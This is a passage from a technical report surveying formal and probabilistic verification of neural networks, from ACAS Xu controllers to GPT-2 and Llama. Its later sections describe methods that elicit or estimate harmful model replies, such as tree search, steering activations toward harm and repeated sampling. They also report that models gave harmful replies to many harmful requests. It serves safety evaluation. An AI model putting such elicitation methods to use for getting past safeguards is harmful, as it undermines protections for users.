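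The ACAS Xu proofs concern a single advisory, so they do not establish that an aircraft following a series of advisories will avoid a collision. Proving that requires closed-loop verification, which includes both the controller and the physical system it steers.

A closed-loop tool starts with a set of possible states, such as ranges for two cars' positions and speeds. It bounds the commands that the network could give in those states, then uses equations of motion to compute all the states that could follow. It repeats this for every control step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered. Each step loosens the bounds somewhat, as each layer does within a network, so long runs with frequent control steps are especially hard to verify.

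The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark was a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the controller must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, each taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

The tool CORA gave mixed results on a system that is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It proved that the aircraft would avoid the danger zone for two of four initial vertical speeds if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chose the worst acceleration, this held for only one of the four speeds. Both cases used the same network, so the proof also depends on assumptions about the pilot.

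These controllers are much smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, but a spacecraft-docking benchmark remained unsolved for another year. Its controller has only two hidden layers, but the speed limit changes non-linearly with distance. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but CORA's computed sets grew too large to be useful. Another tool, JuliaReach, could prove safety only when the range of initial velocities was halved. A benchmark with a pole balanced on a moving cart is also difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times.

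### Choosing a method and training for it

A practitioner first has to decide whether an incomplete method is enough. Incomplete methods take much less compute and suit cases with a wide safety margin or thousands of properties to check. The competition included a simple baseline, SuperSimple, that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple ran without a GPU, which may explain part of the gap, but most of the proofs in this competition seem to have needed more than a single pass of bounding.

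A practitioner who chooses a complete method also has to choose what to split. Dividing the input ranges works well when the network has only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu. Thousands of pixels give too many ranges to divide, so tools for image networks usually split on ReLUs instead. Shrinking the input region until the proof succeeds can also help, although the result then covers fewer situations.

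A developer who controls training can make the network easier to verify. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The organisers supplied one controller trained conventionally and another trained on sets of states, so that each update accounted for a whole region around a state. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the conventional controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach, a closed-loop tool built on α,β-CROWN, had to divide the initial states into 640 pieces for the conventional controller and 25 for the set-trained one, which was the only one of the two that JuliaReach could verify.

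This kind of training makes image classifiers less accurate. Ordinary classifiers correctly label well over 90 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be provably robust on the same set. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5 percent of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it labelled correctly and for which a verifier also proved local robustness, was 66 percent. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57 percent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35 percent.

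Even these networks can be slow to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six such networks. The competition used 60 instances from this set, deliberately including many hard ones, and the winner solved 38. The researcher who proposed the benchmark sees complete verification as a major obstacle to further progress, because better training has little practical value if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time.

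### When there is no proof, or a wrong one

A timeout or an "unknown" result does not show whether the property is true, which can make networks hard to compare. A wider version of the 2/255 network had a lower certified accuracy, 60 percent, but the verifier timed out on 14 percent of images, compared with 7 percent for the narrower one. If both networks were in fact robust on every image that timed out, the wider one would be slightly ahead, at 75 percent against 73. The published figures therefore do not show which network is more robust.

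Wrong answers are more dangerous because they look like right ones. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but most tools give no similar evidence for a proof. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, when it gave 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

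Benchmarks can also fail to expose an unsound tool. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling, and its developer states that its "proved" answers are unsound, yet it gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu without penalty. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have been right, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" might have scored just as well. Ladner and colleagues want more rigorous soundness tests and, in the longer term, proofs that a separate program can check.

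Rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can undermine a proof even when the algorithm is sound, and different machines may round differently. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

The 2026 competition addressed this by requiring every counterexample to lie exactly within the specified inputs. The organisers then ran the network on each counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof. This rule allows tools to contradict each other. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received both answers. Neither tool lost points,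 presumably because the counterexample was within the tolerance. An engineer can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter property whose margin is larger than any plausible rounding error.

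## Attempting the same proof on a language model

A transformer is a stack of layers with known weights, so a verifier can in principle propagate bounds through it as it does through an ACAS Xu network. But the bounds start to loosen at the attention step, and after a few layers they are too loose to prove anything.

### Why the bounds loosen so quickly

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to that point and takes a weighted average of their values:

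sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ

The second line, called softmax, turns the scores s into weights a that sum to 1. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has d = 64, so each score is a sum of 64 products.

When a specification covers many inputs, both factors of each product vary. Suppose q and k are single numbers between −1 and 1. A linear upper bound on qk must be at least 1 at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), so it must be at least 1 halfway between them, where the true product is 0. Linear bounds on a ReLU are loose too, but splitting its input range at zero makes the ReLU exactly linear on each piece. For the product, halving the ranges of q and k gives four pieces, each with a quarter of the error, and no number of splits removes the error.

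Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this product makes attention hard to verify. A layer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. If the query can vary and each token can be anywhere in a box, finding the worst-case output of one head is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, an efficient algorithm can find the worst-case output exactly. This helps in the first layer when an attacker can change only the tokens before the last one, because the last token's query stays fixed. In later layers, that query can vary because it depends on the changed tokens.

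Softmax causes a smaller problem. Suppose a verifier has limited three attention weights to 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Softmax weights must add up to 1, and the three lower limits already do, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A verifier that treats the ranges separately would still allow the second weight to equal the first. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how much precision a verifier loses when it ignores the sum.

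Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so each result depends on the whole list. Zhang and colleagues show that, before the learned rescaling, no result can exceed √(n − 1) for a list of n numbers. For GPT-2 small, where n is 768, this maximum is about 27.7. It keeps the bounds from growing indefinitely, but it is the same for every input, so it is too loose to prove much about any particular one.

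Unlike an image classifier, a language model runs many times to produce one output. A 200-token reply takes 200 runs, and a proof about one run covers only one token. If the verifier cannot rule out a second candidate at each step, it has to consider 2²⁰⁰ replies, or about 10⁶⁰. Each choice also changes the next input by a whole token, which takes it far outside any small box. If the program picks tokens at random from the full vocabulary, a "never" requirement is strictly false, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

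### From sentiment classifiers to GPT-2

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first verification algorithm for transformers. The algorithm lets the embeddings of chosen tokens move within a small ball and computes linear bounds on the output, using a separate forward pass to reduce the computation needed for attention. In 2021, Bonaert and colleagues published a method that uses the fact that softmax weights sum to 1. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) reports only these two earlier lines of work, both tested on sentiment classifiers. Its goal was to find the exact size of the smallest change that alters a transformer's prediction, instead of a bound on it.

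The two vision transformers in the annual verification competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Each must keep the same label for an image when every pixel can change by up to 1/255. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's proposers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear operation once training ends. The networks label only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly.

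Methods have improved since. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) verifies many cases that earlier tools could not, and its advantage grows with depth. Ataei's bounds for every single head of GPT-2 small are tighter than those of CROWN and alpha-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of proof to the largest models. They describe a set of inputs by polynomials in shared variables. The product of two polynomials is another polynomial, so multiplying queries by keys adds no error. However, multiplying two polynomials with h terms each can produce up to h² terms, and a method that works layer by layer soon has too many. On a four-layer toy transformer, such a method proved nothing in the last two layers. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate all the earlier layers at once by a linear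 function around the original input, and add a remainder to cover the error.

They first tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same throughout a box around the input:

| Model and layer | Box (±) | Proved | No counterexample found | CROWN | Intervals | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 5 s |
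| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 2,700 s |

The fourth column gives the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, which is an upper bound on the true share. In GPT-2 small, the gap between this upper bound and the proved share widens from 2.5 to 30 percentage points after one layer. CROWN does worse than plain intervals in every row because its errors on softmax grow rapidly as it works backwards. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, 2.9 times as many as GPT-2 small, but its second layer took about 120 times as long.

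Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small's final output on 50 inputs. For 45 of the inputs, the most likely next token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates throughout a box of ±0.002. It stayed ahead of every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 for 20 inputs. They know of no earlier end-to-end result for a model this large.

The result is weaker than an ACAS Xu proof in two ways. First, for anything beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues estimate the remainder by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor of 2. This estimate is good evidence, and they found no counterexample in 450 tests, but it is not a proof. They have a formula that would give a true bound, but that bound is much looser. Second, the box extends only 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest replacement token. It contains no text other than the original, so even a perfect proof would not cover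 a customer who changed a single word.

### Splitting a verifier across GPUs

Memory is one practical limit on the size of network a verifier can handle. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin took two techniques used to train large models on many GPUs, adapted them for verification, and tested them on two 48-gigabyte GPUs.

The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds between the GPUs. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. That network has more than a billion weights, so CROWN can handle a large parameter count if the network is shallow. In deeper networks, the GPUs would have to keep exchanging data to get precise bounds for the neurons inside each divided section. The implementation uses intervals there instead, which caused the errors of up to 792 described in the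 previous section of this report. Those errors occurred in a network with three divided sections. In a network with only one, the bounds were off by no more than rounding error.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. Each GPU assembles a layer's weights just before using them and discards them afterwards. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks, but each GPU still had to hold all the bound coefficients.

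These savings disappeared in complete verification. With branch-and-bound, alpha-CROWN needs a separate set of per-neuron slopes for every branch it is processing. In one six-layer network, the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs raised peak memory per GPU slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes.

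### The distance to a frontier model

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, about 3,300 times as many as GPT-2 small and 5.3 million times as many as the larger of the competition's transformers.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin's measurements allow a rough estimate of the memory needed. They ran complete verification on the competition's two-layer transformer, which has about 75,000 parameters and 0.3 megabytes of weights. This took 1,020 megabytes on each GPU, or 3,400 times the size of the weights. If that ratio held for Llama, whose weights take 1.6 terabytes at four bytes per parameter, verification would need 5.5 petabytes, the combined memory of about 115,000 of their GPUs. The true figure could be very different, since memory use depends more on the numbers of tokens, neurons and branches than on the weights. Still, the largest AI data centres have that many GPUs, so the attempt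 might not fail for lack of memory.

Time is a bigger obstacle. If every split doubles the number of branches, a computer a million times faster can only go 20 splits deeper, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The same arithmetic applies to better algorithms. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reuses bounds that other tools discard, which eliminated up to 96 percent of the branches on one benchmark. That 25-fold reduction is equivalent to fewer than five splits. The paper also estimates that computing the best possible bounds for every neuron of a transformer with 76,000 parameters would take 152,000 optimisations for each branch.

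Running a single bounding pass on more hardware produces the same loose limits sooner. The calculation would also apply to only one next token, given one email and the box around it.

### Extracting an automaton and checking that

Another approach is to replace the model with something simpler and verify the replacement. Agarwal and colleagues propose a weighted automaton, in which each token has a weight for moving between any two states. The automaton scores a string by multiplying the weights along each possible path and adding the products. Standard algorithms can compare two automata or combine one with a rule.

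The extraction works as follows for a transformer with one attention layer:

1. Rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which reads the tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary. Here the summary consists of g, the logarithm of the sum of exp(s) so far, and f, the weighted average of the values so far.
2. Make a table, called a Hankel matrix, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the network's output for the two joined together.
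3. Approximate the table by one of low rank r, in which every row is a combination of just r rows, and read off an automaton with r states.
4. Draw samples from the model and test statistically whether the model's distribution of strings is close to the automaton's.

The first step is exact. For each new token with score s and value v, the update is:

g_new = log(exp(g) + exp(s))

f_new = f + exp(s − g_new) × (v − f)

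After the last token, f is the output of the attention layer. The published construction divides by the total again, apparently by mistake, and leaving out that division corrects the construction. The scores depend on the last token's query, so the network has to start over for every new token.

Whether the third step works depends on the model. If the output halved with each additional token, every row of the table would be a multiple of the first, and one state would be enough. Nobody knows how many states a useful language model would need.

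The table is too large to compute in full for a language model. It has 63 × 63 = 3,969 entries for two symbols and beginnings and endings of up to five symbols. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has about 10¹⁰ entries even if beginnings and endings are limited to one token. The method also needs another table of that size for each token in the vocabulary, which brings the total to about 10¹⁵ runs of the model. Sampling part of the table would take fewer runs but add error.

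Agarwal and colleagues' proofs concern a one-layer transformer, and they report no measurements of the resources needed for a working language model. Even a successful extraction would give a weaker guarantee. They measure the distance between two distributions by summing the differences in probability over all strings. If that distance is 0.01, the probability of any given kind of reply can differ by up to 0.005. An automaton that never promises an excessive refund could therefore be within that distance of a model that does so in one reply out of 200.

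### Compact proofs

If researchers understand how a network solves its task, they may be able to prove that it works without checking every input or splitting every neuron. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means working out which algorithm a network's weights implement. They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

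Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and each list has four. Running the network on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A simplified compact proof relies on the observation that the network attends to the largest number and copies it:

1. Compute the attention score for each combination of a last number and a number in the list. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them.
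2. Find the smallest margin m by which a larger number outscores a smaller one. The largest number then receives at least 1/(1 + 3 × exp(−m)) of the attention, which is 98 percent for m = 5.
3. Show that copying this number raises the score of the right answer by more than the remaining 2 percent of attention can raise the score of any wrong one.

With lists of ten, there are 10¹⁸ lists to run but still only 4,096 scores to compute. However, the limit can be well below the network's true accuracy. If 41 barely outscores 40, the argument fails for lists containing both, and the proof has to count those lists as errors even if the network gets them right.

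Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter limits. They found that a key obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure adding up. This is a serious concern for large models because researchers can explain only part of what the weights do.

Later work has applied similar ideas to parts of real language models. Zhang and colleagues examined two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, which earlier researchers identified as detecting repeated names. For 60 sentences with a repeated name, they tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same within a box of ±0.0005. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. These first-layer proofs do not depend on sampling. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*,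 Somani (2026) extracts the part of a transformer responsible for one behaviour and uses a solver to check claims about it, such as whether a given connection is necessary. The claims cover a finite set of inputs and a short list of candidate answers.

For larger models, researchers often study a simpler stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, which approximately reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of labelled features. A proof based on those features applies to the real model only if the stand-in is accurate for every input the proof covers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to bound the error of such stand-ins for GPT-2. The errors were substantial and grew in later layers. Training a stand-in for one layer with verification in mind reduced the error bound by about 90 percent. Even then, when synonyms replaced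 words in the sentence, they could prove that a feature would stay in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features.

Ladner and Althoff checked each layer of GPT-2 separately, for a set of activations built from sample sentences, because the verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. Their results are therefore not a proof about the model as a whole.

### Would better methods be enough?

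There is reason to expect that verification will work on larger models. Ladner and Althoff propose proving one block of layers at a time. For each block, the verifier would assume a box of possible inputs and show that the block's outputs always fit inside the next block's box. The number of proofs would grow only in proportion to the number of blocks. For the sixth-layer stand-in they studied, the box they could handle was about five times too small, but they suggest that retraining parts of the model could help close the gap. The NeuralSAT verifier's developers have also proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

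AI may speed this up. Two researchers and a coding agent built the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof, so an AI system could in principle write one about a large network, even if the proof were too long for any person to read. NP-hardness means that no method is likely to be fast for every network, whether a person or an AI system invents it. But a trained network may be much easier to analyse than the worst case, so NP-hardness does not rule out such a proof.

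The opposing view is that computing power is a lesser problem than defining what counts as an error. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21 percent of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym. In those cases, a verifier with unlimited time would correctly find that the prediction is not robust to synonym replacement. But a different next word can be acceptable, so this finding doesn't establish whether anything went wrong. Likewise, with unlimited computing power the shop could run its model on every possible email and still have no formula for deciding which replies were misleading.

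The two views apply to different requirements. "Never request a refund above the price paid" has an exact meaning, so better verifiers might one day prove that the model itself obeys it. However, a short program between the model and the payment system can already enforce that rule easily. A proof about the model would be most valuable for requirements that no such program can check, such as honesty, but nobody has managed to write those requirements as formulas.

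## Bounding the probability of a failure

A developer who cannot prove that a model never fails can still try to limit how often it does. Instead of requiring f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X, the specification then becomes:

P(f(x) ∉ Y) ≤ p, for x drawn from D

D is an input distribution, such as the emails the shop receives in a normal month. The evidence comes from running the model, not from analysing its layers, so testing a larger model takes more compute but is no harder in principle. However, the result still allows some failures and applies only to inputs drawn from D.

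### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose the shop draws n emails at random from D, runs the agent on each and finds no improper refund. The calculation for failure-free test miles in the first section, solved for the failure rate p, gives the 95 percent upper limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 0.1 percent, so a shop that gets 1,000 emails a day could still pay one improper refund a day. A limit of one in a million requires three million clean trials. At one cent per run, those trials cost 30,000 euros for each new version of the agent.

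One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact limits for any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form, in which the upper limit is about 3.7/n and the lower limit is zero when there are no failures.

Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than setting an upper bound on it. According to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tester needs about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million.

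### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a guarantee around one input. It was developed for image classifiers and works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and classify them all.
2. Answer with the most common label.
3. Compute a lower limit p_A on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, using the Clopper–Pearson method.

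If p_A is above one half, the answer stays the same for every image within a certified radius R of the original:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Moving the image by a distance d, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, also moves its noisy copies. The label's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This bound stays above one half as long as d is less than R. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64.

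Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula in 2019. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their smoothed classifier was both correct and certified for changes of up to 0.5 on 49 percent of test images. The method needs no access to the network's weights, so it worked on networks far too large for the verifiers of the time. But sampling limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, R is at most 3.8σ at 99.9 percent confidence, and increasing σ makes the images harder to classify.

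Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so the versions for text replace, hide or delete words at random. *SAFER*, one of the word-substitution methods described earlier, samples from its lists of permitted replacements and certifies that the majority label is the same for every permitted version of the email.

Randomly hiding words can guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same despite arbitrary changes to a few of them. Suppose a classifier labels a 20-word email many times, each time seeing only four randomly chosen words, and the most common label wins. If an attacker changes two words, 63 percent of the possible four-word selections contain neither of them, so the vote can shift by at most 37 percentage points. A label with at least 90 percent of the vote therefore keeps at least 53 percent and still wins. With three changed words, the vote could shift by 51 points,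 so the label is no longer guaranteed to win.

Smoothing requires a short list of answers to vote on, because a thousand freely written replies usually have no majority. It suits a yes-or-no refund decision or a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the model's ordinary answer, so the shop would have to pay for every run in the vote on every email. One of the two changed words may also be "not", in which case the label should change but the guarantee keeps it the same.

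### A lower limit for one prompt

When the prompt is fixed, the only randomness is in the choice of tokens. Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability p that the reply is harmful. Sampling gives an upper bound, but the lower bound stays at zero until a harmful reply turns up. They therefore search the tree of possible replies, in which each branch is a token and the probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The harmful replies found in any part of the tree have a total probability of at most p, so that total is a lower bound that holds with certainty.

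The search works as follows:

1. Take 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and subtract the model's average activations on the harmless ones from those on the harmful ones. The result is a direction associated with harm.
2. Score each unfinished reply by how well its activations match this direction, multiplied by its probability.
3. Extend the reply with the highest score by each of its K most likely next tokens.
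4. If a safety check labels a partial reply harmful, add its probability to the total and stop extending it. The method assumes that a harmful beginning stays harmful however the reply continues.

A poorly chosen direction makes the search less efficient, but the limit remains sound.

The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4, and each run was limited to 1,000 generated tokens. In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. At the standard randomness setting, sampling put the probability of a harmful reply between 0 and 5.2 percent, and the tree search raised the lower limit to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the lower limit was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one H100 GPU.

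A positive lower limit proves that a failure is possible, which refutes any claim that the model "never" gives such a reply. It cannot show that the model is safe, however low it is, because the search may have missed most of the harmful replies. For Llama, the upper limit was still more than 100,000 times the lower limit.

### Model checking a short tree

A search that also tracked the harmless replies could give an upper limit on the probability of a failure. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a search tree of this kind with a tool called LLMChecker. PCTL is a logic for expressing questions such as "what is the probability that the text ever becomes biased?"

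At each step, LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has kept k tokens. It groups all the other tokens into a single state that it does not explore. A program scores the text in every remaining state, for example by counting gendered words. Storm, a standard tool for checking probabilistic systems, then computes the exact probability of the event within the explored tree.

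The tests used models with up to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for continuations of "The player won because" that lean towards male terms:

| Model | Tokens generated | α | k | States | Time | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2 | 0.9 | 9 | 499 | 30 seconds | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 | 0.9 | 32,000 | 9,637 | 11 minutes | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 5 | 0.8 | 15 | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.2% |
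| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.8 | 15 | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.8 | 15 | 255,085 | 13 hours | 3.65% |

These probabilities are exact for the tree but not for the model. If each step keeps 80 percent of the probability, five steps keep only 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, and the cap on k can reduce this further. The 3.65 percent for Mistral is therefore a lower limit. The upper limit must also include the probability in the closed states, which could bring it to about 70 percent or more.

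The longest texts in the tests had ten tokens, and α was only 0.6, so the tree may keep as little as 0.6 percent of the probability over that length. To get an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of a failure in a 200-token reply, the tree could discard no more than about five billionths of the probability at each step, which would make it far too large to build.

### Keeping a model to its subject

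Domain certification limits the probability of an output for every possible prompt, including one written by an attacker. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, achieve this with an algorithm called VALID. It adds a small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, to a capable general model:

1. The general model L reads the prompt x and proposes a reply y of N tokens.
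2. The guide G, which never sees the prompt, computes the probability G(y) of producing the same reply.
3. The system sends the reply only if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y), where k sets how strict the test is.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, after which the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows directly from the third step. On each attempt, the system can send y only if L proposes it and the test accepts it. The test accepts it only if L's probability of proposing it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T attempts, the probability that the whole system M sends y is therefore limited by:

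M(y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The right-hand side does not contain x, so no prompt can raise it. Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and y is a 20-token recipe. If a guide trained on refund emails assigns the recipe an average probability of 2⁻⁸ per token, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁶⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸.

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical questions, L was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of permitted texts, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95 percent of the off-topic texts in all three areas. Stricter limits made the system less useful for answering medical questions. Llama alone answered 73.4 percent of a set of them correctly. The score fell to 66.7 percent when every off-topic reply in a sample had to have a limit of at most 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7 percent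 for 10⁻¹⁰. The guide adds little computation per attempt because it is much smaller than L, but someone has to train it and the system may need several attempts per reply.

This guarantee holds against an adversary for a model with billions of parameters, but it covers only one exact reply at a time. The shop would want to limit the probability of any off-topic reply. Adding up the inequality over all off-topic replies of N tokens gives a limit of T × 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide writes one. For k = 5 and N = 20, the factor 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. For the limit to be below one in a million, the guide would have to write off-topic text less than once in 10³⁶ replies, which no test could confirm. Emde and colleagues regard the full sum as intractable and instead report the highest limit among the replies in a finite sample.

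The guide also scores the reply without its context. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about showering. Emde and colleagues add that the guide often cannot tell apart similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID could stop the refund agent from writing poems or giving tax advice, but its guide would learn to assign a high probability to sentences like "your refund of 900 euros has been issued".

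A better guide can improve the trade-off. In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) don't train a guide from scratch but fine-tune a pretrained model with a billion parameters on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 answers about other subjects. Two versions of their method, PRISM, rejected off-topic text more reliably than VALID and gave tighter limits, though PRISM still limits one reply at a time.

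### Estimating rare outputs

The shop usually cares about the total probability of failure over many inputs or replies, which may be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in the test, then corrects for this. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, which makes the estimated failure rate correct on average. For example, a failing email that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in the shop's inbox counts as a thousandth of a failure.

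Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. The methods they tested were limited to 65,536 runs.

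Two of the methods used importance sampling, with gradients to find input tokens that make the target output more likely. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each of the model's final activation vectors into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods based on activations because a failing input may be impossible to find. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that produces a particular output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

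All of these methods estimate the probability of a failure without bounding it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show how the estimates go wrong on the same small models. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because the parts it recombines are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

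Parulekar and Liu's own method uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one activation vector in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on, six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The method gave less biased estimates, but they varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on which errors do more harm. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures may prefer one that tends to overestimate their probability.

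Other researchers estimate the probability of whole behaviours in larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and alters the model. It adds a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful replies more likely, then reweights the replies by their probability under the original model. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights.

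Their results also show that testing one reply per request can miss harmful replies that repeated sampling finds. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

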